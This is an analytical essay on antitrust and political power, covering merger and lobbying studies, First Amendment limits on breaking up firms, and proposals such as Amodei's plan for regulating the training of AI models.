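In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) start from a theory about who keeps the gains from lobbying. Suppose a change in the law would save every company in an industry $5 a unit. If the companies compete hard, they have to pass most of the saving on to customers, so they gain little by lobbying for it. If two of them merge and face less competition, they can keep more of the $5 and have more reason to lobby. Customers may then be harmed by both higher prices and rules that favour the merged company.

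They tested this on two decades of mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions by companies registered with the SEC. One method followed companies' lobbying before and after a merger, and the other compared companies with different degrees of exposure to mergers. In a summary for Harvard's corporate governance forum, Cowgill and colleagues (2025) report that the merging companies' spending on lobbying rose by 15 to 35 per cent, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical company. These figures imply that a typical company had been spending about $500,000 a year.

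The increase lasted, and it was largest for big companies, for industries that were already concentrated, and for mergers between direct competitors. Trade associations also lobbied more, and companies were more likely to set up their first lobbying office or political action committee (a fund for campaign donations). The evidence that donations increased was weaker.

These results do not entirely prove that mergers cause lobbying, because a company might merge and lobby for the same reason, such as a coming change in regulation. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political* described an earlier version of them as intriguing but not yet robust enough for antitrust enforcers to use. Still, the increase in lobbying persisted, so the companies were probably not lobbying only to get their deals approved.

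McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, compared whole sectors of the economy using nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017, covering more than 42,000 participants. They reasoned that if market power brings political power, sectors in which a few companies make most of the sales should also be sectors in which a few participants do most of the lobbying. Instead, they found a negative correlation, which was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Concentrated sectors also did not spend a significantly larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

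The largest companies were often not the largest lobbyists. On average, only about 39 of the top 100 companies by revenue were also in the top 100 by lobbying spending in a given year. Apple often had the highest revenue of the six technology companies that McCarty and Shahshahani examined, but after 2012 it spent less on lobbying than any of the others except Twitter. Companies spent more on lobbying as they grew, but this spending grew more slowly than their revenue.

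Hovenkamp points out that both sets of findings can be true. Suppose two toothpaste makers together spend $1 million a year on lobbying, while thousands of small estate agents spend $10 million through their association. The toothpaste makers merge and raise their spending to $1.25 million. The merger has led to more lobbying, but the concentrated industry still lobbies far less than the fragmented one. How much an industry lobbies depends heavily on what it wants from the government, and mergers can increase lobbying without being its main cause.

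The merger study is better suited to showing cause and effect because it follows changes over time. McCarty and Shahshahani call their own work mainly descriptive. They also had to use broad sectors such as manufacturing, which includes both aircraft and biscuits, so the sector average could easily hide a monopoly in one product. Together the studies give some support for stricter merger control, but much less for breaking up a company just because its industry is concentrated.

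### Influence that lobbying reports miss

Randy Kim, a municipal lawyer, argues in The Sling's *The Abundance Movement’s Blindside* that lobbying reports cover a shrinking part of political influence. After Congress tightened the disclosure rules in 2007, many lobbyists started calling themselves strategic consultants, who did not have to report their work. After the Supreme Court allowed unlimited independent election spending in 2010, that spending rose sharply while total lobbying levelled off. Kim cites Elon Musk, who spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election.

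The timing fits Kim's account but does not show that the same people moved their money from one channel to the other. McCarty and Shahshahani cite research suggesting that companies usually add other kinds of influence to their lobbying rather than replace it. Kim's argument also concerns rich owners more than large companies, and a break-up may leave owners as rich as before. John D. Rockefeller became richer after the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, because he owned shares in all the successor companies.

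A company may also have influence because officials or voters need it. Competition Policy International's *The Understated Relationship Between Market Dominance and Political Influence* describes an economic model in which a policymaker can favour one company over its competitors. In the model, the policymaker and the company develop a relationship that benefits them both and weakens competition.

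Gratton and Lee (2026) go further in *Market Power Is Power*, arguing that a company can avoid regulation without lobbying, donating or persuading anyone. They call the mechanism political hold-up. Suppose a company could have chosen a safe design at the start, but instead builds a service that is worth $50 a year to each voter and does $30 of harm. Once the service exists and is hard to change, a ban would cost each voter $50 to avoid $30 of harm, so voters put up with the harm. If a rival offered a harmless service worth $45, a ban would cost each voter only $5, and they would support it.

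Gratton and Lee conclude that a company's power to avoid regulation corresponds to standard measures of its market power. This gives neo-Brandeisians a reason to worry about monopoly that does not depend on lobbying figures. It also suggests that ordinary competition policy would reduce a company's political power, because voters with a good alternative have less to lose from regulating the company. But the mechanism depends on people using the product, so it would not explain the power of a company that keeps its best model for its own staff.

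Neither lobbying study measures power that comes from a capability. If a company uses its model to break into computers, or an army cannot fight without the company's software, lobbying reports will not show how much power the company gains. The companies in the data also had to pay people to influence officials, whereas a very persuasive AI system could do some of that work for the cost of running it. The negative result for concentrated industries is therefore no reason to worry less about a leading AI company, and the positive result for mergers can't be used as evidence against one that has never merged.

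### Hovenkamp's practical objections

Hovenkamp shares the worry about the political influence of wealthy people and businesses, but thinks antitrust is the wrong response. His first objection is that protecting democracy is too vague an aim to guide enforcers. He asks how many break-ups would be enough and which contracts would have to end. He argues that an aim that can justify any answer gives officials unlimited discretion.

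This is a serious problem for a law that lets an enforcer decide when a company has become too powerful. It matters less for a rule that nobody may own both a cloud business and an AI model, because a judge can apply that rule without discussing democracy. Legislatures often have to draw somewhat arbitrary lines, as Germany did when it set its threshold for television audiences at 30 per cent. Hovenkamp could fairly reply that a clear rule may still be a bad one, and that an appeal to democracy does not show whether separation would do more good than harm.

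He also thinks other laws would work better. He says breaking up large companies to limit their influence is like banning every car that can go faster than 25 miles an hour to stop speeding near a school. He would regulate lobbying and campaign donations directly. That would cover some of what a leading AI company might do. Federal law already prohibits companies from giving money or services to candidates for federal office, so a company that let one candidate use its best model for free could well break the law. But campaign finance law does not cover a company's ability to attack computer networks, or the influence it gains when an army depends on it.

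Hovenkamp's third objection is that smaller companies can combine their influence through associations. Four of the five biggest spenders on lobbying between 1999 and 2017 were such associations. The National Association of Realtors ranked second, even though its members' market is very unconcentrated. If a court split one company into ten, the ten could still pay for the same lobbyists. Pooling is less of a problem when power comes from a capability. Two AI companies can lobby together, but if one refuses to supply the army, the army can still turn to the other.

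Lambert and Cooper (2023), in *Neo-Brandeisianism's Democracy Paradox*, add that the reforms would themselves concentrate power. If the FTC gave up the consumer welfare standard and wrote general rules for business, three unelected commissioners could control much of the economy. They also objected that the commissioners were hard to remove. Since June 2026 the president has been able to fire them at will, which answers that objection but concentrates the power further. A statute with detailed rules would leave both the commissioners and the president with less discretion.

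### Petitioning, speech and ownership

Hovenkamp argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government, would probably prevent antitrust law from limiting political influence. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to win laws against competing trucking companies, and had made it look like the work of independent citizens. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers. In *Pennington* (1965), it confirmed that competitors may work together to influence officials. This protection is known as Noerr–Pennington immunity.

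The Court based *Noerr* partly on its reading of the Sherman Act, which Congress can amend. But the Court also said that a different reading would raise important constitutional questions. An enforcer therefore could not treat a company's lobbying as the offence, and courts would very likely strike down a new statute that allowed this.

Two cases about election spending create a broader difficulty. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down limits on independent spending in support of a candidate. It called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen the voices of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In *Citizens United* (2010), it applied similar reasoning to companies. Hovenkamp infers that Congress could not break up a company to reduce its political voice. He adds that even if Congress had this aim in 1890, that aim may be irrelevant today, because courts cannot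 enforce a purpose the Constitution forbids.

His argument is strongest when a law singles out companies for what they say. In 1934 Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Nearly all of these papers opposed Huey Long, the senator who dominated the state's politics. The Supreme Court struck the tax down two years later. If legislators complained about chatbots' opinions and then limited the size of AI companies alone, courts might strike down that limit too.

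General ownership rules are safer. The Court held in 1945 that the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had to obey the Sherman Act like any other business. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), it upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, and accepted that preserving many sources of information was an important aim. In a 1968 case about burning draft cards, it said it would not strike down an otherwise valid law because of legislators' private motives.

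These decisions give less protection to laws that try to adjust the balance of opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court wrote that Texas had no valid interest in correcting the mix of views on social networks. A law that separated cloud computing from AI models would probably survive, since both businesses could go on saying whatever they liked. Its sponsors would still be wise to defend it on grounds of competition and security, so Neo-Brandeisians might have to play down their political reasons for a law in order to save it.

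### When the target is a capability

Laws about dangerous capabilities face a weaker constitutional objection, because breaking into a computer is not protected speech. Computer code can be speech, but courts have let Congress restrict what it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program expressed ideas to people who could read its code, but found that the law targeted what the program did. A law that required a company to secure an AI model that can hack computers, or to get a licence before using it, would have a similar defence.

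A rule about publishing an AI model's design could raise First Amendment problems, even if a rule about operating the model did not. In nuclear energy, for comparison, American companies have needed a federal licence to run a commercial reactor since 1954, whatever their share of the electricity market, and nobody treats running a reactor as speech. But when the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, it faced a serious First Amendment challenge. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

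The objection is much stronger when the capability is persuasion. If a company uses its model to write advertisements for a candidate without consulting the campaign, *Citizens United* protects the advertisements. Congress could hardly ban them for being too effective, since persuading voters is the point of political speech. It would have more success with disclosure requirements, which the Court upheld in the same case. For example, a law could require the company to tell people when its chatbot is campaigning, though they might be persuaded anyway.

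Under the Constitution, Congress is therefore fairly free to control military power that comes from AI, but much less free to control influence over voters. This is a problem for neo-Brandeisians because their main concern is self-government.

### Amodei's plan to regulate training

Under the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026, a dangerous model would be enough for the government to act. He argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back when something looks wrong. The government could therefore block training it judged too risky. Each developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

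This would apply to the hypothetical leader even if it had no customers. Officials would not have to define a market, find exclusionary conduct or wait for a merger. They would need evidence about what the model could do, which outside testing and evaluators inside the company are meant to provide. The waiting period would also make it harder for the leader to use its best model to extend its lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "speed limit" the most novel part of the plan and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

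Under Amodei's plan, a regulator would look for dangerous training, and political power is only indirectly a reason for the plan. A model could pass every safety test, follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still give that owner great influence over a government, and the regulator would have no ground for objecting. Narechania and Sitaraman's rules might at least give other companies access to such a model, while Amodei's plan would leave it with the company that built it.

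The two approaches could also conflict. If the government blocked a rival's training run but allowed the leader's, the public might be safer from accidents but more dependent on one company. Karpf agreed in September that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses that objection because the government would make the final decision, although the head of a leading AI company would still have written the first draft of the rules.

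Congress could make a company that trains the most capable models accept both safety checks and limits on which other businesses it owns. It could also require the company to supply the armed forces and their other contractors on equal terms. These duties could depend on a model's measured abilities, so an enforcer would not have to prove monopoly or political influence.

Any such law would be politically difficult to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts that some members will want strict regulation. But the administration prefers light regulation, and without the president's support a bill would need a two-thirds vote in each house to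 become law.
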